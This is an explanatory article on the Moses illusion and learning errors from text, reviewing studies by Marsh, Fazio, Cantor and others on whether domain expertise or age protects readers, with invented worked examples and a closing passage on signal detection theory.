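# How far domain expertise and age protect readers from learning errors in text

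## How learning from planted errors is measured

People often read a false statement without noticing the error, even when they know the fact it contradicts, and some of them later repeat the statement as true. The standard example is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" The usual reply is "two", even though most of those who give it know that Noah took the animals aboard in the biblical story and say so when asked directly. Psychologists call this slip the Moses illusion. They count it as a case of knowledge neglect, which means failing to use facts stored in long-term memory that would have exposed a false claim.

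Experiments on the illusion began in 1981, and later ones tested how people answered a factual question after failing to notice an error. Both kinds use planted errors, which are false statements that experimenters deliberately put into a question or text. Because the experimenters wrote the errors, they know how many a reader was shown and which fact each error contradicts.

Someone trained in chemistry, or someone who has had seventy years to pick up general knowledge, knows more of the facts that could expose an error, so one would expect them to miss fewer errors. This matters in practice because AI developers pay people with professional training to judge AI-generated answers in their own fields. Whether knowledge protects these readers depends a good deal on whether protection means noticing the error or not repeating it.

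### Questions with a false premise

Erickson and Mattson (1981) ran the first experiments with questions of the Moses kind. According to Büttner's doctoral thesis, *Moses and the Ark* (2002), participants saw one sentence at a time on a computer, for five seconds each, and the experimenters told them beforehand that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer. Even so, participants answered 52.3% of the faulty questions as if they were sound, despite having the relevant knowledge (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020, *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*). That is about two of the experiment's four faulty questions, a small number on which to base a percentage. Participants missed the error in the Moses question more often than average. The psychologist Lisa Fazio writes in The Conversation that 80% of them missed it, even after a warning and an example of a faulty question.

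Erickson and Mattson then turned the same material into statements, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked people to mark each one true or false. The rate halved to 26.5%, even though the falsehoods were the same, so a percentage from one such experiment is a poor measure of how careful readers are in general. Comparisons between groups who saw the same material in the same format are more informative.

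Later experimenters use dozens of questions and a more explicit routine. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, describe theirs in enough detail to follow step by step:

1. The experimenters tell participants to answer sound questions normally, to respond "can't say" to any question that literally has no answer, and to respond "don't know" if they lack the answer. They give a sample of a faulty question, about the holiday on which people top a decorated tree with a bunny rabbit.
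2. A computer shows the questions one by one. It picks at random which of them appear in the faulty version and which in the sound version.
3. The participant speaks the answer aloud, and the computer then displays the correct response.
4. At the end, participants answer a plain question about each fact, such as who brought two animals of each kind into the Ark. This last step is the knowledge check, a separate test of whether the participant knows the correct fact.

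Detection means noticing a planted error while reading or answering, and a reply of "can't say" to a faulty question counts as detection. The miss rate is the share of the errors present that a person fails to detect. Many papers instead give the illusion rate, the share of faulty questions that people answer as though they were sound. The illusion rate is slightly lower than the miss rate because replying "don't know" to a faulty question, such as the Moses question, counts as a miss but not as an illusion.

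Detection rates have to be read alongside false alarms, which are "can't say" responses to sound questions, because a participant who said "can't say" to every question would detect every planted error without showing any skill. Kamas and colleagues counted both, and the false alarms changed their conclusion. Before the test, participants studied the true facts, sometimes with the name in capitals ("NOAH took two animals...") and sometimes with the answer in capitals ("Noah took TWO animals..."). Participants who had studied the capitalised name detected 75% of the faulty questions, against 63% for the capitalised answer, but their accuracy on the sound questions was lower, at 90% against 94%. On a score that combines detections with false alarms (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing), they got 0.896 against 0.865, a difference well within chance. Capitalising the name had made people more willing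 to answer "can't say" without making them better at telling a faulty question from a sound one. Any group that flags more errors than another, including experts, may likewise just be more willing to flag them.

The answer "two" is also ambiguous, because people may notice Moses and politely answer the question the experimenter obviously meant to ask. Reder and Kusbit tested this in 1991 by telling some participants to ignore small slips and answer the gist, and others to flag every slip. If people were noticing the errors and overlooking them, flagging ought to be the easier task. But Kamas and colleagues report that participants answering the gist were faster and made fewer errors.

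Speckmann and Unkelbach addressed the same doubt with 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty. Every question offered the correct response to a faulty one, worded as "can't say" at first and as "This question can't be answered in this form" in a later experiment. Their 98 students still answered an average of 9.74 of the 20 faulty questions as if they were sound, and 200 online participants did so on 52.6% of them. In another experiment, students could earn up to €12 on top of their fee, with deductions for wrong answers, which lowered the average only from 9.58 to 8.05. Some of those who answer "two" may be humouring the experimenter or not trying very hard, but most seem to have missed the error.

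### Stories followed by a test

A faulty question shows whether a person misses an error while answering. Testing whether the error stays with them requires a delay and a second task. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had participants read short stories that contained information about the real world, some of it wrong, and then take a general knowledge test after a short delay.

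The Conversation article describes a sample story about a summer job at a planetarium. The narrator correctly mentions Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon, and later says "that Saturn is the largest planet", which is a planted error. A test afterwards mixes questions on these points (what is the largest planet in the solar system?) with questions on facts that no story mentioned (which precious gem is red?). Some experiments, such as those in *Inferring facts from fiction* (Butler, Dennis and Marsh, 2012), use correct, misleading and neutral references. A neutral reference touches on the subject without supplying an answer. For example, the narrator might mention the largest planet without naming it.

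Reproduction means giving a planted error as the answer to a later factual question, such as writing "Saturn" when asked for the largest planet. Reproduction alone overstates the story's effect, because some people already believe this before reading the story. Researchers therefore subtract the rate at which people give the same wrong answer without having read it, measured with neutral stories or with questions on facts that the stories left out. The difference is called suggestibility.

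Marsh and her co-authors found that reading a correct or incorrect answer in a story made people more likely to give that answer on the test. The effect held for well-known facts as well as obscure ones, and reading the stories repeatedly strengthened it. After a week, the stories had the most influence on questions that participants had already answered in the first session. The test itself therefore affects later answers, and giving an error as an answer once seems to help it stick. Reading an error can also stop people from giving the right answer without making them give the wrong one. A reader who would have said "Jupiter" may leave the line blank, which counts towards neither reproduction nor suggestibility.

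The story procedure doesn't show whether a reader noticed an error. A participant who answers "Jupiter" may have caught the error in the planetarium story or may have missed it. Experimenters can ask readers to judge each sentence as they go, but this changes what they want to measure. Readers who check for errors sentence by sentence learn fewer of them, according to Fazio's article in The Conversation, although they still learn some. A general warning is much less effective. In the first experiment of *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), warnings about errors in the stories did not reduce students' reliance on them. A detection rate from a sentence-by-sentence task therefore comes from readers who are on guard, and it probably overstates how often ordinary readers notice errors.

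### Which facts count as known

By Büttner's definition, the illusion occurs only where the individual "can be shown to have the correct knowledge". If a reader answers "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, but has never heard that the Ark was Noah's, her answer is no evidence about whether knowledge protects people. Researchers therefore exclude the facts that a participant turns out not to know and calculate their rates from the rest.

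The measured failure rate can depend a good deal on which items are counted. In the sentence-by-sentence task that The Conversation describes, readers caught about 30% of the errors, though their prior knowledge should have let them catch at least 70%. They therefore missed about 70% of all the errors. If the errors they caught were all ones they had the knowledge to catch, they missed at least four in seven (57%) of those. The second figure is the relevant one for judging how much knowledge helps a reader. Restricting the count to known facts made hardly any difference among Speckmann and Unkelbach's online participants, who knew the fact in 73.2% of cases. Their illusion rate was 54% over all questions and 52% over the known ones.

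Most experiments with faulty questions check readers' knowledge at the end. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) explain in *Memory and the Moses illusion* that this can distort the results, because people who miss an error in a question become more likely to use it in answering later questions, including those in the knowledge check. For example, someone who knew the story of Noah might miss the substitution of Moses in a question about the ark, then answer "Moses" when the check asks who took the animals aboard. The scorer would conclude that he never knew the story and exclude him from the count for that item, even though he had missed an error he had the knowledge to catch. Bottoms and colleagues conclude that the usual analysis probably underestimates the illusion.

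The problem is worse for suggestibility. If the final test also served as the knowledge check, everyone who gave the planted error would count as not knowing the fact, so measured suggestibility for known facts would be zero whatever effect the story had. Asking readers afterwards what they used to know would not solve this either. After reading the stories in the 2003 experiments, participants were more inclined to believe they had known the facts all along, including for wrong answers that hardly anybody gave without reading the stories.

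Some researchers test what participants know before giving them the text. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013) asked general knowledge questions two weeks before participants received the stories. The planted errors can't affect answers given beforehand, but the early test can bias the results in other ways. A question about the inventor of the light bulb may remind readers of Edison or hint at the experiment's purpose. Readers with the fact fresh in mind may be harder to fool, which would make suggestibility look too small. Lucky guesses make it look too large, because they count facts as known that the reader never knew. Fazio and colleagues looked separately at questions that participants had answered correctly with the highest confidence, where lucky guesses should be rare, and found that participants reproduced errors there too.

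*Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors* tested the effect of refreshing readers' knowledge before they read stories containing errors. In one experiment, participants studied questions with their correct answers either a few minutes or a week before they read misleading references in the stories. In two others, they had to retrieve the answers themselves. Recent study protected them, but retrieval did not. A knowledge check with questions alone is therefore probably fairly harmless, but showing participants the right answers shortly before they read would give them the protection that the experiment is meant to measure.

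A third option is to estimate readers' knowledge from other people's answers. Speckmann and Unkelbach did this for their first experiment, putting the plain questions to 120 students from the same population, who answered 69.7% of them correctly. The experiment cannot contaminate these norms, but they measure how common a piece of knowledge is, not whether a particular reader has it. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, a study of people's tendency to judge repeated statements truer than new ones, used both norms and an individual check after the experiment, which seems sensible when every method has a known fault. Even a well-timed check can be too strict, because it usually requires people to produce the correct name, and a person may see that Moses is wrong without being able to recall Noah.

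### A worked example

In this invented example, a reader's stories contain 40 planted errors. A knowledge check shows that she knows 30 of the 40 facts they contradict, so the other ten are excluded. While reading, she notices 18 of the remaining 30 errors. On a later test, she answers 6 of the 30 questions with the planted error. On questions about 30 matched facts that she also knows, and that the stories mentioned only neutrally, she gives the corresponding wrong answer once.

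Her miss rate is 12 of 30, or 40%. Her reproduction rate is 6 of 30, or 20%, compared with 1 of 30, or about 3%, without exposure. Suggestibility is the difference between the two reproduction rates, 5 of 30, or about 17 percentage points.

The 12 errors that she missed and the 6 that she reproduced need not overlap neatly. They might fall like this:

| Invented reader, 30 known facts | Later gave the error | Later did not | Total |
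|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the error while reading | 1 | 17 | 18 |
| Missed the error while reading | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Total | 6 | 24 | 30 |

Seven times she missed an error while reading but still answered the later question correctly. She could follow the planetarium story without thinking about Jupiter, but to answer a question about the largest planet she had to recall which planet that is, and she still knew. Once she noticed an error and later repeated it anyway, perhaps because she remembered the sentence but forgot that she had rejected it.

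A second invented reader knows the same 30 facts and also gives one wrong answer without exposure to the errors. He misses 18 errors but reproduces only 3, so his miss rate is 60% and his suggestibility is about 7 points. He detects fewer errors than the first reader but is less misled by them, so he would rank above her in an experiment that reported only the final test and below her in one that reported only detection. Which ranking matters depends on why he is reading. If he reads for himself, his later beliefs matter, and he does well. If he is hired to find errors in a text that other people will use, his own good memory doesn't help them, because the 18 errors he missed are still in the text.

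## Three views of how far knowledge protects readers

Psychologists agree that people sometimes repeat errors that contradict what they know, but they disagree about when readers use that knowledge. On the vigilance view, people compare a claim with their beliefs as they read it, so those who know more accept fewer false claims. On the good-enough view, readers often skip the comparison because making it every time would take too much effort. On the retrieval view, knowledge helps mainly later, when readers have to answer a question and recall the correct fact, whether or not they noticed the error while reading. The labels are shorthand, and the positions overlap. Elizabeth Marsh has co-written papers behind two of them.

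### Knowledge as a filter

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have mental mechanisms that protect them from being misinformed by others. They call this protection epistemic vigilance, and it includes checks on a speaker's competence and honesty as well as on what the speaker says. They reason that speakers want to affect their listeners, and a false statement may do that as well as a true one. Listeners who believed everything could lose more than they gained by listening. Yet people rely heavily on what others tell them, which suggests that they sort good information from bad well enough to benefit overall.

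Hugo Mercier, one of the co-authors, now calls the same idea "open vigilance". In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he notes that humans take in vastly more from one another than any other great ape does, while chimpanzees generally ignore a human who points to where something is. He thinks people could become this open only because they check what others tell them, and he rejects the view that our ancestors were gullible and slowly learned to be suspicious. He also thinks that people today go wrong mainly by rejecting accurate information, as when those who distrust vaccines turn down the correct account they have heard somewhere.

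An argument of this kind shows at most that trust is beneficial on average. It doesn't establish how many errors about planets or religious figures a person accepts, since such errors rarely do harm.

Sperber and colleagues propose that listeners check a new claim against the beliefs they bring to mind to understand it. This takes little extra effort, whereas nobody could compare each claim with everything they believe. Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is 22. You know that doctors train for many years, so you must either doubt Lucy or give up the belief that Gil is a doctor. Your choice depends on how much you trust her and how firmly you hold the belief. You can dismiss a claim from an unreliable source, and you may correct a weakly held belief when the source has authority. If you are confident of both the source and your belief, you usually have to stop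 and think.

Knowledge could make readers more likely to recall a fact that contradicts the text, and more likely to trust that fact over the text. An astronomer who reads that Saturn is the largest planet has both advantages, but she can still miss the error, because the check depends on which beliefs come to mind. Sperber and colleagues themselves call it "imperfect but cost-effective". A person can understand the question about Moses by thinking of the flood, the animals and the number two, without thinking of Noah. So the Moses illusion doesn't refute the vigilance view. It would count against the view if people who know much more about a subject caught hardly any more of the errors in texts about it.

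The main experimental dispute is over whether people believe first and check afterwards. In the early 1990s the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed participants statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and after each one signaled whether it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal later tended to remember false statements as true. Gilbert concluded that people accept a statement automatically and need a further step to reject it. Sperber and colleagues reply that it makes no difference to anyone if a claim about a Monishna is false, so participants had no reason to spend effort on it. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment in 2005 with statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", they did not find automatic acceptance.

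That reply works less well against another of Gilbert's experiments, which Marsh and Yang describe in *Believing Things That Are Not True* (2017). Participants played the judge and read crime reports, knowing that the sentences in red were false. Those who had to do a second task at the same time recommended longer prison terms after reading false details that made the crime worse, such as that the robber had a gun, a detail highly relevant to a judge.

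The philosophers Porot and Mandelbaum, in *Belief*, draw on this work to argue that believing a claim is effortless and comes before rejecting it. They accept that people can also reject a claim because it conflicts with their background beliefs, but they think people seldom make the effort unless they expect an attack on their beliefs. However, neither of Gilbert's experiments shows how stored knowledge affects belief, because his participants knew nothing about Monishnas or the robbery beforehand and learned from labels which statements were false.

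### Reading that is good enough

Marsh, Cantor and Brashier (2016), in *Believing that Humans Swallow Spiders in Their Sleep*, also start from people's limited time and attention, but reach a less flattering conclusion. Carefully comparing everything with stored knowledge would be too taxing, so people accept what is "good enough" and miss errors that are close to the truth. Marsh and colleagues regard this as a side effect of habits that usually serve people well. Most of what people hear is true, so believing it is a sensible default.

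Conversation gives people another reason to be lenient. Marsh and Yang note that everyday speech is full of mistakes, and a listener who stopped at every one would be tiresome company. People are also relaxed about the accuracy of their own speech. In a study by Marsh and Barbara Tversky, Stanford students kept a four-week record of when they shared memories with others. They considered a third of the retellings that contained distortions, such as omissions or embellishments, to be accurate. One student, complaining to friends about a dinner guest who had criticised the cooking, left out the guest's compliment about an appetiser but still labelled the story "complete and accurate".

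Partial matching is the more detailed version of this account. A reader who meets "Moses" in the question about the Ark compares the sentence roughly with her memory of the story. Moses and Noah are both male biblical leaders, so the sentence fits well enough, and she goes on to work out the number of animals. If the question names Nixon instead, the fit is so poor that people usually notice. Kamas and colleagues report that people spent, if anything, longer on the wrong name when they missed the error than when they caught it, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that readers skip over the name.

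Extra time or attention doesn't reliably help either. In The Conversation, Fazio describes how she and her colleagues slowed down a recording of their stories and, in a separate attempt, printed the critical information in red and told readers to attend to it. Both changes made participants more likely to give the errors as answers later. Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, conclude that readers knew which information to evaluate but became suggestible because they failed to monitor it for errors. Paying attention to an error without checking it probably just makes it easier to remember.

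Much of the evidence that knowing a fact is not enough to protect readers comes from two studies. In one, Bottoms and colleagues asked participants questions that contained errors, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, and varied how common these faulty questions were. Participants overlooked many errors, but caught more of them when errors were more common. The errors they missed tended to return in their later answers, even when they had known the correct fact beforehand.

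More than one view can explain why readers caught a larger share of errors when errors were more common. A good-enough reader may check more when checking finds errors more often. Sperber and colleagues would expect the same of a vigilant reader. They compare vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where people watch one another's movements without thinking about it and do so more closely when they need to. Some of the improvement may also come from readers flagging more questions overall, since people who expect errors tend to reject sound questions too. Whatever the cause, a high detection rate in an experiment full of errors probably overstates how well the same readers would do on a text that contains only a few.

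The later answers are harder to reconcile with a strong filter, but Bottoms and colleagues warn that checking knowledge after the questions can give misleading results. Fazio and colleagues avoided that problem by testing knowledge two weeks before participants read the stories. A participant who had correctly named Edison as the inventor of the light bulb might read that "Franklin invented the light bulb". On the test after the stories, participants reproduced such errors even where they had been most confident of the correct answer, and the stories affected answers about facts they had known as much as answers about facts they hadn't.

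If people checked what they read against what they knew, and the check usually worked, the stories should have had a much smaller effect on readers' answers about familiar facts. A vigilance theorist can reply that readers have little at stake in a story about someone else's summer job. But when other experimenters paid students for correct answers to Moses questions, the students missed only slightly fewer errors than before.

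The equal effect, however, is a difference between two rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people give a certain wrong answer to 2% of questions on known facts without reading the story and to 17% after reading it, while for unknown facts the figures are 10% and 25%. The story adds 15 points in both cases, but people still give the wrong answer less often when they knew the fact. Equal suggestibility therefore means that knowledge did not weaken the story's influence, though knowledgeable people may still give fewer wrong answers overall.

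Readers who know the fact do have some protection. Vanderbilt University's *Fact or fake* (2020) reports that Duke undergraduates noticed the error in more than half of faulty questions but missed it in 41%, even though they could later give the correct fact.

Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, studied what happens when people miss an error. They asked questions such as who found the glass slipper that Snow White left at the ball. Participants gave a quick first answer while doing a second task, and could then take as long as they liked over a final answer. Some people avoided the illusion without needing time to deliberate. Those who fell for it were less confident than they were on sound questions, even in the hurried first round. Beucler and colleagues conclude that a correct and an incorrect intuition compete. The loss of confidence might only mean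 that the wrong name made the question feel slightly odd, but it is hard to explain if readers never consult their knowledge. The good-enough view is more convincing if it means that readers compare the text with their knowledge only shallowly, rather than not at all.

### Knowledge that helps at the test

The retrieval view comes mainly from research on ageing. Older adults have more trouble than younger adults remembering particular events, but their ability to use general knowledge stays stable or improves. Umanath and Marsh (2014), in *Understanding How Prior Knowledge Influences Memory in Older Adults*, review evidence that this knowledge can both support older people's memory and cause errors in it. They ask whether people use prior knowledge only to fill a gap after their memory has failed. According to a summary on the news site PsyPost, older adults who rely on prior knowledge may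 find it harder to put old information aside when learning something new, but may also be more resistant to learning new errors.

A reader of the planetarium story can pass over Saturn without thinking of Jupiter, but a later question makes her search her memory for the planet's name. She may recall Jupiter from long-term knowledge, Saturn from the story, or both. Marsh and colleagues likewise describe competing representations in memory. If Jupiter comes to mind more readily, she answers correctly even though she missed the error.

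On the retrieval view, older adults should be more likely to recall the correct fact instead of the error, for two reasons. They have had decades to strengthen their memory of the fact, and they remember the particular story less well. Experts should also have stronger memories of the facts in their own field, because they use them constantly. Neither group has to be better at noticing the error, so the retrieval view is compatible with the good-enough view, which mainly concerns what happens during reading.

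The two-week experiment is still hard to reconcile with this view. Participants had already retrieved the correct answers once, often with great confidence, yet the stories influenced them as much on those facts as on facts they didn't know. Perhaps an error read minutes ago in a story can come to mind more readily than an older fact that a person knows well. In other experiments, too, retrieving the correct answers before reading failed to protect people, but studying those answers again did protect them. Being able to retrieve a fact is evidently not enough. The fact has to come to mind more readily than the error, and that might be true of an expert or a seventy-year-old even when it isn't true of the average participant.

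### What each view predicts

Some entries in this table are inferences from the general accounts rather than predictions that their holders have made.

| View | Experts in their field: detection | Experts in their field: reproduction | Older adults: detection | Older adults: reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | Much better than novices | Much lower, because they reject errors as they read | Better than younger adults where they know more | Lower, because they reject more errors |
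| Good enough | Somewhat better, but errors close to the truth still pass | Somewhat lower, but errors they miss can return as answers | Little or no better | Little or no lower |
| Retrieval | Not necessarily better | Lower, even for errors they missed | Not necessarily better | Lower, even for errors they missed |

To distinguish between the vigilance and retrieval views, researchers need to measure detection as well as reproduction, preferably in the same people, because either view could explain a lower rate of reproduction.

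### Where the views part

In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) tested whether expertise stops readers from missing errors or only makes them miss fewer. Comparing experts with novices can mislead, because experts know more facts and so can catch more errors. Suppose that, in a set of 100 errors, an expert knows the facts needed to catch 90 and a novice knows the facts needed to catch 50. If each catches half of the errors they could catch, the expert finds 45 and the novice 25, although the expert is no better at using what she knows. If expertise is a strong filter, experts should miss a smaller share of the errors about facts that both groups know. If their advantage disappears on those facts, their training has given them more knowledge without changing how they read.

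Researchers also disagree about whether knowledge explains why older adults repeat fewer errors from stories. An older reader may avoid repeating an error because she knows the right answer, or because she has forgotten the story. If forgetting explains the advantage, older adults should also learn less from the true statements in a story, and their advantage should extend to facts they never knew. If knowledge explains it, the advantage should be concentrated on facts they do know, and they should replace the error with the correct answer instead of leaving the question blank.

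On the good-enough view, whether an error gets past readers depends mostly on how close it is in meaning to what it replaces. Readers tend to miss Moses in place of Noah but notice Nixon, and Fazio reports that readers of her stories don't come to believe that Pluto is the largest planet. Sperber and colleagues also include the reader's trust in the source, how much the claim matters to her, and which beliefs she has in mind. On the retrieval view, an error does lasting harm when the correct fact is slow to come to mind later, however plausible the error looked on the page. Ease of reading may also matter, since participants in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* sometimes relied on it even when they knew enough to judge a statement.

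Expertise might protect readers better when they are hired to judge AI-generated answers in their own field, because they are reading to find errors. On the vigilance view, this is close to the best case, since these raters have relevant knowledge, a reason to care whether a claim is false, and a warning that it might be. On the good-enough view, they may still miss errors, because an error in an otherwise sound and well-written answer may be close to the truth. If most answers are right, raters are also working in the condition where Bottoms and colleagues' participants caught fewer errors.

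On the retrieval view, the order of work matters. A rater who remembers the correct fact the day after approving an answer has remembered it too late. If she works out her own answer before reading the machine's, she has to search her memory while what she finds can still affect her judgement.

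## Domain experts: tests in their own field

The most direct test of experts in their own field comes from Cantor and Marsh, who asked graduate students in biology and history to answer questions from both subjects and watch for errors. One history question was "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" The forty-niners went to California in 1849 to look for gold, so anyone who answered "California" had missed the error. Fazio gives a biology example in The Conversation: "Water contains two atoms of helium and how many atoms of oxygen?" The first element should be hydrogen.

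Cantor and Marsh reasoned that people have encountered the facts of their own field many times and know them particularly well. If ordinary readers miss errors only because they remember the relevant fact poorly, a biologist should immediately notice that "helium" is wrong.

The biology students were less likely than the history students to answer the faulty biology questions, and the reverse was true for the history questions. On a later test, students were also less likely to reproduce the planted errors from their own field. But expertise did not eliminate the illusion, and some biology graduate students still tried to answer a faulty question about how many oxygen atoms go with the helium.

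Testing both biologists and historians on both subjects makes the advantage easier to interpret. If Cantor and Marsh had compared only biologists with the general public, a gap might have meant that graduate students are more careful or have had more practice at exams. If they had tested only biologists on both subjects, a gap might have meant that the errors in the biology questions were easier to spot. Neither explanation can account for biologists doing better on biology while historians do better on history. The advantage is therefore specific to the subject, and a graduate education doesn't seem to make people good at catching errors outside their field.

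### Knowing more or using it better

An expert can beat a novice by knowing facts that the novice lacks, or by making better use of facts that they both know. The helium question suggests the second explanation, because nearly all history graduate students have presumably heard of H₂O. If most of the biology questions were this elementary, the biologists' advantage came largely from familiar facts, such as water containing hydrogen, coming to mind more readily as they read. The forty-niners question is less clear. An American biologist probably learned about the gold rush at school, but one who grew up elsewhere may never have heard of it, and so had no relevant knowledge to use.

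The errors that experts missed are easier to interpret than the ones they caught, because a biologist who overlooks the helium error is unlikely to have done so out of ignorance. Cantor and Marsh conclude that even overlearned and accessible knowledge doesn't guarantee that a person will retrieve it. This is hard to reconcile with the view that knowledge is a strong filter against errors.

The drop in reproduction is harder to attribute to one of the competing views. Suppose, with invented numbers, that historians miss 50 of 100 errors in biology questions and biologists miss 30, and that both groups later repeat a fifth of the errors they missed and none of those they caught. The historians then repeat 10 errors and the biologists 6, but only because the biologists missed fewer. Under the retrieval view, biologists should also recover from more of the errors they missed and repeat, say,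 only 3 of the 30. Telling the two patterns apart requires checking how each student later answered the questions where they had missed the error.

The improvement in detection does count against an extreme version of the retrieval view, in which readers use their knowledge only at the test. The students' knowledge helped them notice errors while they were still reading the faulty question.

Students may do better in their own subject only because they feel entitled to challenge a question there. The later test is some evidence against this, because a student who objects on a hunch hasn't worked out that "helium" is the wrong word and so has less protection against repeating it. But the number of errors caught can't show which explanation is right.

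### Errors in bold type

A reader could miss "helium" because her eyes skipped the word, rather than because she failed to use her knowledge. Readers are more likely to skip predictable words, and a biologist who sees "Water contains two atoms of" can guess the rest. If skipping is the cause, expertise might even make readers more likely to miss errors, because experts can predict more of the words in a sentence about their field.

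Cantor and Marsh therefore bolded and underlined the errors. The illusion persisted, even among experts answering questions in their own field. They inferred that people probably had not simply skipped over the errors. This inference fits the longer reading times that Kamas and colleagues reported for wrong names that people failed to catch.

The students read under unusually favourable conditions, because they knew the subject, had been told to look for errors, and saw typography that marked the word that was wrong. An astronomer reading a magazine article has only the knowledge of the subject.

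Bold type makes it likely that the students read the word, but they could have had different reasons for not mentioning the error. A student may have read "helium", registered a light gas, and gone on to the oxygen without comparing the word with anything. Or she may have compared it and decided it fit well enough. Prompting readers to check helps the first student but does little for the second, who checked and still accepted the error. A student may also have noticed the error and politely answered the intended question, but this is less likely when students are asked to report errors.

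Emphasis can also mislead. Bold type usually marks what is important, and textbooks use it for terms that students should learn. Readers have little practice in treating it as a sign of error, which may be why red print backfired in Fazio's stories. Emphasis should have been more useful to Cantor and Marsh's students, who were watching for errors, but seeing an emphasized word still didn't ensure that they checked it.

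Research on inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in full view while attending to another task, also suggests that skill at a task does little to help people notice other things while doing it. A meta-analysis of 14 studies with 1,153 participants found that 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed the unexpected object. The studies were few and mostly small, so that difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison with reading is loose, since an unexpected object usually has nothing to do with the task, whereas the wrong element is part of the question. In both cases, though, people are attending to something else, as when a reader counts oxygen atoms and misses the helium.

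Cantor and Marsh attribute the remaining errors to the shortcuts people use to judge truth. In *Judging Truth*, Brashier and Marsh divide the evidence for these judgements into base rates, feelings, and consistency with what a person retrieves from memory. The base rate of true claims is, if anything, higher for an expert who spends her days reading competent work by colleagues. Feelings may also work against her, since a sentence full of her field's vocabulary is easy for her to read. Training clearly improves only her ability to check a claim against memory, and that helps only if she retrieves the relevant fact. This would explain why experts make fewer errors than novices but still make some, although it doesn't predict how many.

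### How far graduate students stand in for experts

Graduate students know much more than the public about their subject, but a hospital or journal would not yet call them experts. A practitioner with twenty years in the field has had more time to strengthen the facts she uses, and perhaps to forget the ones she doesn't. A historian of the American West probably remembers better than a student what the forty-niners were looking for, but an ecologist may not have thought about basic chemistry since her exams. Experience should help most with facts used in daily work, so years in a profession are a poor guide to how well someone will check an arbitrary sentence about it.

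A degree programme is a coarse measure of expertise for the same reason. A history student who specialises in medieval France may know little more than a layman about the California gold rush. If some students answered questions far from their specialism, the average advantage in the experiment is smaller than the advantage of a reader who works on exactly the topic in the text. Comparing people on facts they demonstrably know, and on topics they work with every week, would better show how much the narrowest expertise protects readers.

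The students were not randomly assigned to their subjects, either. Those who enrolled in history presumably already liked it, and may have been reading about gold prospectors for years beforehand. The experiment therefore can't show that graduate training produced the advantage. This limitation matters more to anyone hoping to make readers less suggestible by teaching them than to an editor choosing a reviewer, for whom it makes no difference where the reviewer got his knowledge.

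The test questions differ from most professional reading in ways that could make errors either harder or easier to catch at work. A faulty question contains one error in about a dozen words, while a long document may contain hundreds of claims, nearly all of them sound and too many to check one by one. Experts probably miss a larger share of errors in such documents than in an experiment, given what Bottoms and colleagues found about rare errors. But a document also gives them more ways to catch an error. A wrong figure on one page may conflict with a table on another, and a professional can stop to look something up, which nobody can do during a quiz.

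### Errors that no single fact exposes

Professional reviewers also look for faults of a kind that Moses questions don't contain. "Water contains two atoms of helium" contradicts one fact, and a person who recalls that fact can catch the error. But if a report describes, for example, a drug trial in which the doctors chose which patients received the drug, every sentence in it may be true. To see the problem, the reviewer has to realise that the doctors might have picked the healthier patients, which would make the drug look better than it is. She has to know about selection bias, apply the idea to a report that doesn't mention it, and notice that the report lacks something it should have.

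Pooling these faults with factual errors would therefore give a poor measure of knowledge neglect. A reviewer who doesn't report the flaw in the trial may have recalled everything she knew about drugs but failed to follow the reasoning through, or she may have noticed the flaw and judged it too minor to mention. A false statement about the dose would be much closer to what Cantor and Marsh tested.

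Errors found in work that specialists have approved are even harder to interpret. Suppose a chemist approves an exam question whose official answer is wrong, and a colleague later finds the mistake. The chemist may have known the right answer but failed to compare it with the official one, she may never have known it, or she may have worked the problem out and made the same mistake as the question's author. Only the first is neglect, and to tell which happened, someone would have had to test her on that fact, ideally before she saw the question. Ordinary exam checking doesn't include such a test.

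Even the number of surviving errors is uncertain. The count leaves out any errors that both chemists miss because they share the same blind spots, and it may include answers that another specialist would consider correct. Planted errors avoid these problems, which is a good reason to accept questions as artificial as the one about the forty-niners.

### False memories in one's own field

Expertise can also cause errors. In 2007 Castel and colleagues asked people to recall a set of teams from the NFL, the American professional football league. According to *The Not-So-Dark Side of Expertise* (Johnson, Simpson and Brady, 2025), football experts were more likely than novices to "remember" teams that had not been in the set. A likely reason is that experts know every team in the league, so several may feel right, while novices can't falsely recall teams whose names they don't know.

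Johnson and colleagues ran new experiments to check whether expertise makes memory worse. They showed logos to fans of the NFL and of the NHL, the ice hockey league, and then tested whether the fans could tell those logos from new ones. In their own sport, fans more often claimed to have studied logos that were new, as the earlier work would suggest. But they also more often recognised the logos they had studied, because they were more inclined to answer "old" to any logo, studied or not.

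Psychologists separate these two things with signal detection theory. The theory treats each logo as producing some amount of familiarity. Studied logos produce more on average, but the two distributions overlap, so a person has to set a threshold, or criterion, and answer "old" whenever familiarity exceeds it. Memory strength is the distance between the averages, and researchers estimate it with

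d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where a hit is an "old" response to a studied logo, a false alarm is an "old" response to an unstudied one, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Lowering the criterion raises both rates and leaves d′ where it was. Here is an invented fan who sees 100 studied and 100 unstudied logos from each sport:

| Invented fan | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
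|---|---|---|---|
| Other sport | 69 | 31 | 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.0 |
| Own sport | 84 | 50 | 1.0 − 0 = 1.0 |

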